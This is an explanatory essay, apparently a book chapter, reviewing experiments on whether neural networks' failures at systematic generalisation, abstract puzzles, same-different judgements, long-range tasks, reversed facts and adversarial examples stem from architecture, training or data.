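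Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network "can perfectly well implement a Classical architecture", meaning a system that works on symbols, as Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*. So they did not claim that networks could never behave systematically. They objected that connectionism doesn't explain why minds are systematic. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* illustrates this with a language of only four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A list of the four would be enough to speak the language, but it would not explain why every speaker knows all four rather than just three.

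Most later research has tested behaviour, which is easier to measure. In *Generalization without Systematicity* (2017), the cognitive scientist Brenden Lake and the linguist Marco Baroni tested recurrent networks on SCAN, a task they designed. A network has to translate commands such as "jump left twice" into sequences of actions. The vocabulary has 13 words, which form 20,910 commands. When Lake and Baroni trained networks on a random 80% of the commands, the best one got 99.8% of the rest right. Even training on a random 4% was enough for about 93% accuracy.

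The results were very different when the test commands differed from the training commands in a systematic way:

- **Longer sequences.** Networks trained on commands that needed up to 22 actions had to carry out commands that needed 24 to 48. The best design averaged 20.8%. When the researchers told it how long each answer should be, it still reached only 60.2%.
- **A new verb.** Networks learned "jump" only on its own, while they saw other verbs in every kind of command. They then had to carry out commands such as "jump twice". A person who knows "run", "run twice" and "jump" would find this trivial, but the networks failed on almost all of them.

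Lake and Baroni tried 180 combinations of design and settings in search of a network that could pass, and trained each one five times in each experiment. But all of them were recurrent networks that learned from the same kind of data. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) describes a later test of convolutional networks, which generalised better but still made unsystematic errors. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argues that SCAN does not necessarily measure strong generalisation. It also describes an experiment on a different task in which a few recurrent networks learned to combine functions correctly, while others that differed only in their random starting weights did not.

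Other networks soon passed the new-verb test. In 2019, Lake trained one that scored over 99%, and Yuanpeng Li and colleagues built another that scored about 99%. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023), Lake and Baroni said they had met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge itself. They used meta-learning, which trains a network across many small tasks so that it becomes better at learning new ones. Each task had its own invented language. The network saw some example phrases with their meanings, given as rows of coloured circles, and had to work out the meaning of a new phrase. In one task "fep" might mean a red circle and "blicket" might mean "three times", but the words would mean something else in the next, so the network had to learn to use the examples instead of memorising a vocabulary. It was a standard transformer with no symbolic parts.

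Lake and Baroni gave 25 people a similar task, with 14 examples and 10 new phrases. People got 80.7% right and the network 82.4%. On answers longer than any in the examples, people scored 72.5% and the network 77.8%. A network trained with a version of the method also had an error rate below 1% on SCAN's new-verb test. The researchers had trained the network to make two typical human mistakes about as often as people did, which makes its resemblance to people less impressive. Its accuracy is still striking, and it came from a change in training. Another transformer that Lake and Baroni trained without meta-learning predicted people's answers far worse.

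Two groups then examined the trained networks more closely. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* reports tests on 100 random phrases, each presented with every assignment of words to colours, using the same three rules as the original experiment. The network was always right on 51 phrases, sometimes right on 24 and never right on 25. On a phrase very similar to one it had mastered, it gave the intended answer 46% of the time, or 70% if we also accept a second way of grouping the words. Its accuracy on this phrase was 62% when the word used in a new way meant green and 16% when it meant yellow, although the colour should make no difference.

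The network also failed to learn rules slightly outside its experience. It had trained on rules for repeating a circle two to eight times, but it could not learn to repeat one nine times or just once. When the researchers trained another network without any rules that produced four circles, it could not reliably learn to repeat a circle four times, although it had trained on rules for three and five.

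Ignoring the choice of words and colours, Woydt and colleagues found that 179 of the 200 validation tasks used combinations of rules that had already appeared in training. The network may therefore have recognised familiar combinations instead of working out new ones. On its worst test task, it got 41% of the answers right, partly because it confused a word for "twice" with a word for "three times".

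These results show that this network isn't systematic, but not that meta-learning can't produce one that is. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) offers two interpretations of such failures. Perhaps people can recombine ideas in situations unlike any they have met, in which case the network is a poor model of them. Or perhaps people, too, are systematic only in the kinds of tasks for which their brains have prepared them. Nobody has yet tested people on the new phrases. Most adults could surely repeat a circle nine times, but they have spent years counting things, while the network had been trained on only one game. A fairer test would be to train a network on a much wider range of tasks, then give it and people the same unfamiliar rules. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* adds some independent support for meta-learning by describing a network that learned to handle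 combinations of colours and animals missing from its examples.

Fodor and Pylyshyn's question about explanation is harder to settle by experiment. Training a network to be systematic does not show that networks are systematic by nature. But training could itself explain why people are systematic. If every child has to recombine words thousands of times to talk to anyone, we should expect no child to grow up understanding "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" but not "Bill introduced Claire to Ann", even if nothing about the brain's architecture rules out such a mind. Defenders of the classical theory could fairly ask for evidence that ordinary experience is enough to make people systematic.

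They could also argue that a successful network has merely implemented a symbol system. To examine this, Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025), in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, adapted an experiment in which people learned an invented adjective such as "wudsy" from feedback on which objects it described. The rule might be "blue or small, but not both", or "the same shape as a yellow object". Until then, the best models of how people learn such rules were symbolic programs with logical concepts built in. Language models fitted people's answers at least as well. They also made different predictions from the symbolic models about which rules people were using, so they were probably not just running the symbolic solution in another form.

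This is evidence against the view that a network can match human rule learning only by copying a classical theory. It doesn't explain where people's logical concepts come from, because language models learn from enormous amounts of text written by people who already have those concepts.

### Abstract puzzles

François Chollet, an AI researcher, designed the ARC puzzles to test whether a system can work out a rule it has not seen before. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver has to infer the change and apply it to a new grid. In May 2025, Chollet and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2* that OpenAI's o3, then a leading reasoning model, scored 3% on the second version of the test. The third version replaces the grids with small games without instructions, so players have to discover the goal as they play. When it launched in March 2026, people could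 solve every game, but the leading models scored under 1%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3*. Low scores like these encouraged the view that language models recall familiar patterns and cannot reason about anything new.

By November 2026, the scores had changed greatly. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes ARC Prize's figures for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, and gives a score for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

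| Test | Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | o3 | 3% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Leading models | Under 1% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% |
| ARC-AGI-3, setup adapted for OpenAI's models | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% |

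The same model scored almost 30 percentage points higher with a setup that suited it, so some of its failures under standard conditions came from the setup rather than a missing ability. The perfect score likewise depended on both the model and the setup. The standard scores are better for comparing models, and they are enough to show that the failures of March 2026 did not reflect a lasting limit.

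It is harder to say how much of such a success is due to the network. Long reasoning counts as the network's own work because its weights produce every step, though the same network might fail in a single pass. But a success that relied on tools such as Python is consistent with the view that networks need symbolic help. The software that decides what a model sees or remembers can also contain solutions that human engineers worked out. To separate these contributions, researchers would have to give the same model the same puzzles with each kind of help removed in turn.

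Developers can also train models on similar puzzles once a test is public. The new scores refute the claim that no system built around a neural network can solve these puzzles, but they are weaker evidence that these systems can handle any unfamiliar problem.

### Will the next claim fall too?

Reversals like these can make people too quick to dismiss new claims that networks can't do something. In 2002, the philosopher Peter Carruthers wrote that there were "principled reasons" to think that such models could not explain structured thinking or learning from a single example. Rothschild, who quotes him, comments that the opponents of connectionism now seem to have "backed the wrong horse".

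These four claims are not a fair sample. People remember the past-tense debate partly because the reversal was so dramatic, whereas a claim that stays true attracts little attention. This bias affects any estimate of the chance that the next claim will fall. Suppose we count all four as having fallen, at least in the form "no network can do well at this task". Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate a probability from a short record, then gives (4 + 1) / (4 + 2), or 83%. If critics had made 40 such claims and only ten had fallen, the same rule would give 11 / 42, or 26%. Nobody has a complete list, so we cannot know which figure is closer.

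Some limits have lasted. No perceptron with small local detectors can compute the parity of a large grid, and ordinary gradient descent still can't learn parity over a large hidden subset of bits. Image classifiers remain vulnerable to adversarial examples more than a decade after their discovery. Optimists have a poor record too. The machines that newspapers promised in the 1950s took more than half a century to recognise photographs reliably. People in 2010 who similarly generalised from failed promises would have given up on neural networks.

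Critics were often right about the particular networks they examined, and the networks that failed did not later prove capable. The 1986 network would still produce "ated", and the recurrent networks of 2017 would still fail on "jump twice". Progress came from hidden layers, better ways to represent words, new kinds of training or more computation. Rothschild similarly argues that the successes of deep learning belong to networks with many layers, trained by backpropagation and usually built in particular ways, and not to neural networks of every kind.

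The record supports the narrower prediction that claims without a proof will tend to be overturned if they rest on low scores at a well-defined task. Claims proved for networks with a specific restriction have survived, but only for those networks. Claims that networks behave differently from people have also lasted better than claims about accuracy. For example, networks learned the past tense long before anyone could make their guesses about invented verbs resemble people's.

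The more recent claims were overturned faster. Seventeen years passed between *Perceptrons* and the networks of 1986, and it took 30 years to answer Pinker and Prince's criticism about accuracy. But networks passed SCAN's new-verb test in only about two years, and scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% to over 70% in eight months. This may be partly because companies now compete for high scores on famous tests. Nobody has a comparable incentive to build a network that turns "rife" into "rofe" exactly as often as people do, so that difference between networks and people could last for years even if it would be easy to remove.

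## Which failures disappear when the design or the training changes?

A new network that succeeds where an older one failed usually differs from it in several ways. It may have more layers, a different objective and more varied training images, any of which could explain the improvement. To find out which matters, researchers have to change one and hold the others fixed. They have come close to doing this for a simple task, judging whether two shapes are the same.

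### Same or different?

Kim, Ricci and Serre's nine convolutional networks struggled to judge whether shapes were the same in the Synthetic Visual Reasoning Test (SVRT), a set of 23 puzzles. In each puzzle, the learner has to work out from labelled examples which line drawings follow a hidden rule. Some rules concern position, such as whether the largest of three shapes lies between the other two. Others require a comparison, such as whether two shapes are identical. *Same-different problems strain convolutional neural networks* (Ricci, Kim and Serre, 2018) reports the best network's accuracy on each puzzle, which was lower for comparisons than for positions and barely better than guessing on some comparisons.

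The drawings varied from puzzle to puzzle, so the comparison puzzles might have had harder drawings. To rule this out, Ricci and colleagues used the same set of images for both kinds of rule. Each image contained small square patterns of dots, and a network had to judge either whether two patterns were identical or whether they lay side by side rather than one above the other. A network with four convolutional layers learned the position rule every time. It learned to compare patterns less reliably as the images grew. When they were more than 60 pixels wide, over half of the attempts stayed at chance despite 20 million training images.

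Larger patterns did not cause the same trouble, though they can differ in many more ways, so the network was probably not memorising patterns. Ricci and colleagues suggested that it had learned filters that subtract one part of the image from another and give zero when the two match. Each filter works for any pattern, but only when the two patterns are a particular distance apart in a particular direction. Tripling the width of the image from 60 to 180 pixels allows about ten times as many arrangements, and the network would need a filter for each.

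Ricci and colleagues proposed that brains avoid this problem through feedback, which is signals sent from later stages of processing back to earlier ones. Feedback might let a brain pick out one object at a time and group its parts together. In support, they described a network that received each pattern through a separate channel and learned the task easily. But this network had no feedback, and the researchers had separated the patterns in advance. Its success suggests that separating objects helps, but it doesn't show that feedback has to do the separating.

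Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020), in *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, tried the puzzles on ResNet-50, a feedforward network with 50 layers. The earlier networks had at most six convolutional layers, and ResNet-50 had also already learned to classify photographs from ImageNet. They trained a copy on each puzzle with 28,000 images, where Kim and colleagues had used a million, and accuracy was above 90% on all 23 puzzles. These comparisons therefore don't strictly require feedback, though people may still rely on it. Funke and colleagues add that engineers can turn any recurrent network that runs for a fixed number of steps into a feedforward one by giving each step its own layers.

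ResNet-50 was deeper than the earlier networks and, unlike them, had been pretrained on photographs. When Funke and colleagues trained it from random weights instead, accuracy fell only slightly on all but one of the position puzzles but fell more on the comparison puzzles, so depth alone doesn't explain the result.

In *Understanding the Computational Demands Underlying Visual Reasoning*, Vaishnav, Cadene and colleagues (2021) measured how many examples such networks need when they start from random weights. For seven of the puzzles about position, 500 images were enough for a ResNet-50, but one of the comparison puzzles took 120,000. People learn most of the puzzles from twenty examples or fewer, but they have already had a lifetime of practice at seeing.

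Vaishnav and colleagues then added attention, as in transformers, and the network learned the harder puzzles from fewer images. A ResNet without attention learned new puzzles about as efficiently if it had already trained on SVRT images. Changing the architecture and changing the training had much the same effect, so researchers who tried only one could easily have concluded that the improvement required that change.

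### New kinds of shape

High accuracy on a puzzle does not prove that a network compares shapes. In one SVRT puzzle, four shapes form a square when they are identical and a trapezoid when they are not. Vaishnav and colleagues suspect that their networks judged the layout of the group and ignored the individual shapes.

A better test is to change the shapes. In 2022, Puebla and Bowers trained convolutional networks to compare irregular closed outlines, an experiment they describe in *The role of object-centric representations, guided attention, and external memory* (2023). The networks then compared polygons correctly but tended to fail with arrows or figures made of straight lines.

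Puebla and Bowers then tried five newer designs alongside ResNet-50. One divided an image into separate objects, another moved a window of attention around it, and others stored objects in an external memory or passed information through the same layers several times. Three of the five tended to do better than ResNet-50 on the kinds of shape where it did worst, but none did well on every kind. Some had recurrent connections, so recurrent feedback was not sufficient either.

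However, all these networks had learned from a single kind of drawing, and nothing in the drawings indicated that the rule should also cover arrows. Training on more varied images might have helped. In 2023, Alexa Tartaglini and colleagues reported that some vision transformers, which process patches of an image much as language models process tokens, generalised to new kinds of image after first being trained on large collections of pictures. But these transformers differed from the convolutional networks in architecture, size and training, so their success does not show whether the convolutional networks could have done the same.

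### Changing only the training

In *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation*, Gupta, Rane and colleagues (2025) retested the original architectures, with two, four or six convolutional layers, on ten kinds of shape, including the original outlines, polygons, arrows and randomly coloured shapes. With ordinary training on all ten kinds together, accuracy averaged about 50% at every depth, the same as guessing. A few results were exceptions, such as a two-layer network that reached 99% on scrambled shapes and 80% on lines.

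They then trained the same architectures on the same images with meta-learning, which had already helped Lake and Baroni's network to combine invented words. Ordinary training looks for a single set of weights φ that makes the total loss on all the tasks as low as possible. Here each kind of shape counts as a task:

L₁(φ) + L₂(φ) + … + L₁₀(φ)

The method that Gupta and colleagues used, called MAML, looks for starting weights θ that give a low loss after a little further training on each task:

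L₁(φ₁) + L₂(φ₂) + … + L₁₀(φ₁₀), where φₜ = θ − α∇Lₜ(θ)

∇Lₜ(θ) is the gradient of the loss on task t, and α sets the size of the step. In each short training episode, a copy of the network takes this step using 4 to 10 labelled images of one kind of shape. The training program then tests the copy on three more images of that kind and adjusts the starting weights so that the next copy would do better. Learning the details of a particular shape is unlikely to help with the three new images, but learning to recognise whether shapes are the same will.

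Accuracy rose to almost 100% on all ten kinds of shape in networks with six convolutional layers, but stayed at chance on most of them in networks with two. High accuracy therefore required both the new training method and a deep enough network.

To test whether the six-layer network could compare unfamiliar shapes, Gupta and colleagues trained it on all but one kind of shape and tested it on the kind left out, repeating this for each kind. Accuracy was about 95% or better on every kind except arrows, lines and scrambled shapes. It was lowest on lines but still consistently above chance, whereas Puebla and Bowers's much larger ResNets had scored at chance on them.

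The comparison between the two training methods is uneven. The networks trained on identical images, but only the meta-trained network was given labelled examples at test. It was tested in episodes, so it could adjust its weights using 4 to 10 labelled images before it classified new ones. As Gupta and colleagues describe the procedure, this would also apply to the kinds of shape they left out of training, so the network would have had a few labelled arrows before it was tested on arrows.

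Suppose a network has only one weight, w, and two tasks with losses (w − 1)² and (w − 3)². Ordinary training settles on w = 2, where the total loss is 1 + 1 = 2. MAML also produces w = 2 as its starting point. With a step size α of 0.25, one gradient step then moves the weight to 1.5 for the first task and 2.5 for the second, which cuts the total loss to 0.5. Both methods produce the same weight, so the whole improvement comes from adjusting it at test time.

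In the real experiment, the extra examples cannot fully explain the result, because ordinary training had failed with roughly 100,000 labelled images and ten more would hardly have made it succeed. The examples may still have helped the meta-trained network adapt to each new kind of shape. To measure how much, researchers could give the ordinary network the same examples and the same adjustment, or test the meta-trained network without them. Gupta and colleagues did not test the ordinary networks on left-out shapes, but networks that score 50% on familiar shapes would probably do no better on new ones.

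Ordinary training also worked for the larger networks of Funke and Vaishnav, so meta-learning is only one of several remedies. But Gupta and colleagues showed that one of the original architectures can learn to compare shapes without feedback, extra layers or any experience of photographs, which is strong evidence against blaming the architecture for the original failure.

### Choosing between objects and relations

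*Matching Object or Relation?* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, October 2026) extended the question to vision-language models, which accept both images and text, by adapting a test from developmental psychology. A model receives two example images with a made-up name, such as "XXX", and has to choose which of two new images is also an XXX. Both examples might show a small object, a large one and another small one. One new image repeats this pattern with different objects, while the other reuses objects from the examples in a different pattern.

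To choose by pattern, a model has to detect that the outer objects are the same size and the middle one is a different size. Neither choice is wrong, so the results measure preference rather than accuracy. Young children and apes tend to choose the familiar objects, and adults the pattern.

GPT-5.4-mini chose the pattern in 32% of trials and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 43%. Three larger models, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, chose it every time. When the prompt told the two smaller models to think step by step, they chose it in 83% and 100% of trials, respectively. They could evidently detect the pattern, but often didn't use it when they answered directly.

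Minegishi and colleagues also examined models with public weights. In those that favoured the pattern, early layers represented two images as similar if the images contained the same objects, and later layers represented them as similar if they had the same pattern. The smallest version of Qwen3.5 never reached this later stage and chose at chance.

Researchers switched off the three attention heads (separate attention units) that contributed most to choosing the pattern in a version of Google's Gemma 4. The model's direct answers fell to chance, but when it could write a chain of thought, it chose the pattern in every trial with those heads still off. It therefore had another way to reach the answer, which a test of direct answers alone would have missed.

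Some models' preference for patterns weakened as the researchers added more random variation to the colours and sizes of the objects. At the highest level of variation, a small Gemma 4 model chose the pattern about 50% of the time, down from about 75% with no variation, while a larger one stayed above 90%. GPT-5.4's rate also fell from 100% to 82.5% when the relation was equality of number. The difference between the Gemma models suggests that size may matter, but their training may differ too.

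### Tracing a long path

Researchers also blamed architecture for transformers' failure on Path-X, a task in a 2020 set of tests called the Long Range Arena. Each image shows two dots among many dashed curves, and a network has to decide whether a curve joins the dots. It receives the image as a sequence of 128 × 128 = 16,384 pixels, so it has to combine information from distant positions. Transformers scored at chance. In 2021, the task was solved by S4, a state-space model, which carries a running summary along the sequence instead of comparing all the positions with one another. These results suggested that transformers were badly suited to very long sequences.

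Ido Amos, Jonathan Berant and Ankit Gupta challenged this conclusion in *Never Train from Scratch* (2023). They first trained transformers to fill in missing parts of the images, then trained them to classify the same images. The first step used no labels or outside data, yet the transformers scored far above chance on Path-X. The same kind of pretraining also made much of the special mathematical structure in models like S4 unnecessary.

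The likely reason is that labels alone give a network too little guidance. Each label is a single yes or no for 16,384 pixels, and a network that can follow only part of a curve may score no better than one that can't follow it at all. Training a network to fill in missing pixels rewards it for learning how short stretches of line continue. In the parity experiments, training networks on the slope of each line as well as the final answer helped in a similar way.

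Amos and colleagues kept the transformer architecture, so the architecture did not make the task impossible. But training on the labels alone still fails. Standard attention also takes a lot of compute on sequences this long, because it compares about 268 million pairs of positions in each layer.

### Facts learned in one direction

In 2023, Lukas Berglund and colleagues reported that language models that had learned "A is B" often could not answer questions that required "B is A", a failure they called the reversal curse. For example, they trained models on the invented fact that Daphne Barrington directed *A Journey Through Time*. A model might correctly complete a sentence about what Barrington directed but fail to name the film's director. Models can often work out the reverse if the original sentence is in the prompt, so the difficulty lies in recalling the fact from the weights.

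Most explanations blamed left-to-right prediction. A model that processes "A is B" in order learns to predict B from A, but never has to predict A from B. Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, work this out for a transformer with one layer. Let Y(A, B) be the strength with which the word B supports the answer A. If the model gives B an attention weight of α, then B adds

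α × Y(A, B)

to the score for A. Left-to-right training on "A is B" raises Y(B, A), which helps the model to predict B from A. It leaves Y(A, B) unchanged, so in the simplest case the model can only guess at the reversed question. Training raises Y(A, B) if it hides A and requires the model to fill it in.

One remedy is to change the training data. In 2024, Olga Golovneva and colleagues trained language models on text in both normal and reverse order, keeping names intact, and the models did far better on reversed questions. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry warn in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (2026) that adding reversed text may distort the statistics of the language, and compare ways of changing the training objective instead.

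The models learned some facts in both directions, to show that the relations were reversible, but learned the test facts in only one. With ordinary next-word prediction, accuracy on the reversed test facts was close to zero. The researchers then trained a version of Google's Gemma 3 to reproduce each sentence when given a copy with some words hidden. They also tested BERT, an older and smaller model that fills in hidden words using the text on both sides. For the simplest set of facts, they trained small models from scratch.

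| Test facts | Next-word prediction | Next-word prediction after a copy with hidden words | Filling in hidden words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple artificial facts | Near 0% | 99.5% | 100% |
| Fictional celebrities | Near 0% | 45.0% | 86.4% |
| Comparisons between nonsense words | Near 0% | 16.7% | 60.2% |

Gemma still predicted one word at a time from left to right, so generating text this way doesn't make reversed recall impossible. Reversed recall depended on sometimes hiding A during training. When Coda-Forno and colleagues left A visible throughout and hid only other words, accuracy on reversed questions fell to 0% on all three sets.

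They also found little sign that the successful models stored a fact in one form that worked in both directions. A model's internal states for a fact and its reverse were far apart, and a simple statistical test showed no consistent step from one to the other. The models apparently learned each direction separately. This fits the one-layer analysis, in which Y(A, B) and Y(B, A) are separate numbers.

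Diffusion language models differ from left-to-right models in both their training objective and how they generate text. They start with hidden words and fill them in over several rounds. Their training hides words at random, so they regularly have to predict earlier words from later ones. Jeon and colleagues trained two diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream, and three left-to-right models on facts stated in only one direction. On questions about parents and children and on a set of general facts, the diffusion models answered between 35% and 82% of the reversed questions correctly, while the left-to-right models answered at most 16% correctly. One of the left-to-right models, Qwen3.5, can reason before it answers, but the test limited answers to 32 tokens, which left almost no room for reasoning.

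Hiding words is only part of the explanation. Filling in the blank in "___ is B" is a different task from filling in the blank in "B is ___", and what a model learns from one helps with the other only if Y(A, B) doesn't depend on where the words are. Jeon and colleagues tested this in one-layer diffusion models by changing how the network represents position while keeping the data and objective the same. On sequences of ten tokens, accuracy on the reversed task was 12% when the network added position information to each word's representation. It was 43% with rotary encoding, which most current language models use, and almost 100% with ALiBi, which adjusts attention according to distance.

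He, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *DiffER* that diffusion models still have serious trouble with reversed facts. They trained LLaDA on sentences such as "A's parent is B". It answered 92% of questions correctly when they had the same form as those in training. It scored 47% on the reversed question "Who is B's child?" and 25% on another version, "Whose parent is B?". But it also scored only 24% on "Whose child is A?", which asks for B, just as the training questions did. Much of the trouble therefore comes from unfamiliar wording rather than from the reversal.

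He and colleagues attribute the failure to the training and the data, not only the architecture. Training can hide part of a name and leave the rest visible, so the model may not learn the name as a unit. The text also gave each fact in only one direction. Their remedy hides whole names and adds 200 reversed facts and 200 examples that link opposite relations such as parent and child. They describe the improvement as substantial, but accuracy on the two reversed questions rose only to 50% and 26%. This was not a strong test of what balanced data could do, because so few of the 1,513 facts had reversed versions.

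The problem also affects attempts to correct a model's knowledge. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (October 2026) points out that a diffusion model may be able to represent a reversed fact, but editing its weights changes only its answers to questions asked in the original direction. The paper proposes editing the fact in both directions.

### Architecture, training or data?

A change that removes a failure doesn't necessarily reveal its cause, just as aspirin can relieve a headache that wasn't caused by a lack of aspirin. The success of meta-learning doesn't show that the small convolutional networks failed because they lacked it, since adding layers and training on photographs also helped. If two changes work only together, neither explains the improvement by itself.

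When a change to the design or training turns failure into success, whatever stayed the same cannot have made success impossible. The experiments therefore refute the strongest claims against the six-layer convolutional network, the transformer on Path-X and left-to-right generation, namely that they made success impossible. The experiments don't show that these designs are as good as the alternatives, which may need less data or work better on unfamiliar inputs.

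| Case | What researchers first blamed | What removed or reduced the failure | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing familiar kinds of shape | Lack of feedback | More layers with pretraining on photographs, or meta-learning in a six-layer network | Larger networks still needed more examples for comparisons than for positions |
| Comparing new kinds of shape | Convolutional architecture | Pretrained vision transformers, or meta-learning, apparently with a few labelled examples at test | With meta-learning, lower accuracy on arrows, lines and scrambled shapes |
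| Choosing patterns over familiar objects | A general weakness in abstract reasoning | Larger models, or a chain of thought | Weaker preference for patterns when images varied or the relation was harder |
| Path-X | Transformer architecture | Pretraining on the task's own images | Failure when transformers trained on labels alone |
| Reversal curse | Left-to-right prediction | Reversed text, or training that hides A and requires the model to predict it | Many errors on reversed and reworded questions, even in diffusion models |

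## Why do different architectures share the same adversarial errors?

New designs or training methods have removed or reduced many failures of neural networks. Adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network misjudge them, have been much harder to eliminate. Networks with different designs often make the same mistake on the same altered image. This is the strongest evidence that some systematic errors that people do not make are not specific to one architecture. We would expect these shared mistakes if all neural networks had the same built-in weakness, but also if the networks merely shared their training images, objective or learning method.

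### Errors that carry over

An adversarial example transfers if it was made to fool one network and also fools another. Szegedy and colleagues tested for transfer with pictures of handwritten digits. They split 60,000 training images into two halves and trained three small, fully connected networks, two with different layer sizes on one half and a third on the other half. For each network, they looked for the smallest changes to the test images that would make the network get every one wrong, then gave the altered images to the other two networks.

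These minimal changes did not transfer well. The other networks misclassified between 5% and 26% of the changed images, compared with less than 3% for random noise of the same strength. Many more errors transferred when the changes were made stronger in the same direction.

| Training images of the two networks | Layer sizes | Images that also fooled the other network |
|---|---|---|
| Same half | Different | 96% to 98% |
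| Different halves | Same | 27% to 43% |
| Different halves | Different | 22% to 50% |

Random noise of this strength still caused errors on less than 3% of the images. Sharing training images made much more difference than sharing layer sizes, an early hint that the data matter. But all three networks were fully connected and trained by backpropagation on digits from the same collection, so this experiment alone couldn't show how far the problem extends.

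Later work found transfer between much more varied systems. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) note in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* that images made to fool a convolutional network may also fool a decision tree, which classifies by a series of yes-or-no tests and isn't a neural network. They add that an image which fools five networks is more likely to fool a sixth.

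### Small changes that add up

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow and colleagues argued that these errors arise because networks add up so many inputs. Consider a unit that computes a weighted sum of n inputs, w·x. If an attacker adds a change d to the inputs, the sum becomes

w·(x + d) = w·x + w·d

Suppose the attacker can change each input by at most ε. The best strategy is to add ε wherever the weight is positive and subtract ε wherever it is negative, so that every change pushes the sum upwards. The sum then rises by

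w·d = ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = εmn

where m is the mean absolute weight. For example, if the weights are 2, −3 and 1 and ε is 0.1, the sum rises by 0.1 × 2 × 3 = 0.6.

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs instead of three. Suppose m is 0.01 and the attacker changes every input by 1/255, the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record. The sum rises by about 5.9. If the classifier uses the standard logistic function to turn this sum into a probability, a rise from −2 to 3.9 increases the probability of "cat" from 12% to 98%. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically shifting the sum by only 0.015 if the weights are all about equally large.

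Thomas Tanay and Lewis Griffin objected in 2016 that adding pixels can also increase the original sum, w·x, so the attack doesn't necessarily become stronger relative to that sum. Having many inputs is not enough by itself to make the attack powerful. It works best when the pixels of an ordinary image push the sum in opposite directions and largely cancel out, because the attacker's changes can all push it the same way.

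Goodfellow and colleagues thought that most deep networks, though not linear, were close enough to linear for the same attack to work. They used backpropagation to calculate how the loss depended on each pixel, then moved every pixel by ε in the direction that increased the loss. With pixel values between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.25, a linear classifier misclassified 99.9% of the altered digits and a deep network misclassified 89.4%. People can still read digits altered this much. The linear classifier did even worse than the deep network, so depth can't be the source of the problem.

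This account could also explain transfer. If networks trained on the same task all resemble the same linear classifier, a change that fools one should fool the others in the same way. When the deep network and the linear classifier both misclassified an altered digit, they gave it the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. A network of radial basis function (RBF) units, which respond strongly only to inputs close to a stored pattern, agreed with the deep network on 54.3% of their shared errors. Random choice among the nine wrong digits would give about 11% agreement, so even this less linear network made many of the same mistakes. Some of the agreement may reflect which digits look alike.

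The RBF network also misclassified 55.4% of the altered digits, though with low confidence. Such networks don't generalise well, so the researchers tried to build deeper ones that would. Every version nonlinear enough to resist the attack failed to fit even its training images when trained by gradient descent. They concluded that the units which make networks easy to train, such as rectified linear units, also make them easy to fool. If so, different architectures share this weakness partly because they are built from units that gradient descent can train easily.

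### Useful patterns that people cannot see

Small changes can add up, which explains how an attack can have a large effect but not why networks rely so heavily on fragile patterns. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) proposed that networks use these patterns because they help predict the label.

They define a feature as any number that can be calculated from an image. Suppose there are two classes, with labels y = 1 and y = −1. A feature f is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label, so that the average of y × f(x) over images x is clearly positive. A useful feature is robust if this average stays positive even when an attacker makes the worst permitted change to every image, and non-robust otherwise.

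A simplified example is a classifier with two inputs. The first averages 1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1, like a visible but variable difference in shape. The second averages 0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05, like a faint but reliable difference in texture. If the inputs vary independently and follow bell curves, the most accurate classifier gives the second input 40 times as much weight as the first. Suppose an attacker can change each input by up to 0.2.

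| Classifier | Accuracy on ordinary inputs | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Uses both inputs | 98.7% | 7.6% |
| Uses only the first input | 84.1% | 78.8% |

The attack reverses the faint difference but hardly affects the visible one. Ordinary training would produce the fragile classifier, because the training objective rewards only accuracy on ordinary inputs. The example also shows that the two accounts are compatible, since the fragile classifier is linear and the attack works by shifting its weighted sum.

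To find out whether real images contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues created a dataset in which every label looked wrong. They might alter a photograph of a dog slightly so that a standard network labelled it "cat", then store it with that label. In one version, they gave all the images from any one class the same wrong label. They trained new networks on these images in the ordinary way and tested them on unaltered photographs with the correct labels.

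On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the new networks got 43.7% right, compared with 10% for random guessing and 95.3% for normal training. A network that had learned the visible shapes would have labeled the dogs "cats" and scored below chance. The networks must therefore have learned something from the tiny changes that also helped them classify ordinary photographs.

When the wrong labels were chosen at random, accuracy was higher, at 63.3%. But Gabriel Goh showed that the altered images in this version could also carry faint traces of visible features matching their new labels. The 43.7% figure is better evidence because the visible features in that version pointed to the wrong answer.

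Ilyas and colleagues then used this method to study transfer by training five architectures on images they had altered to fool a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that had learned most from these images. We would expect this if errors transfer because different networks learn the same fragile features.

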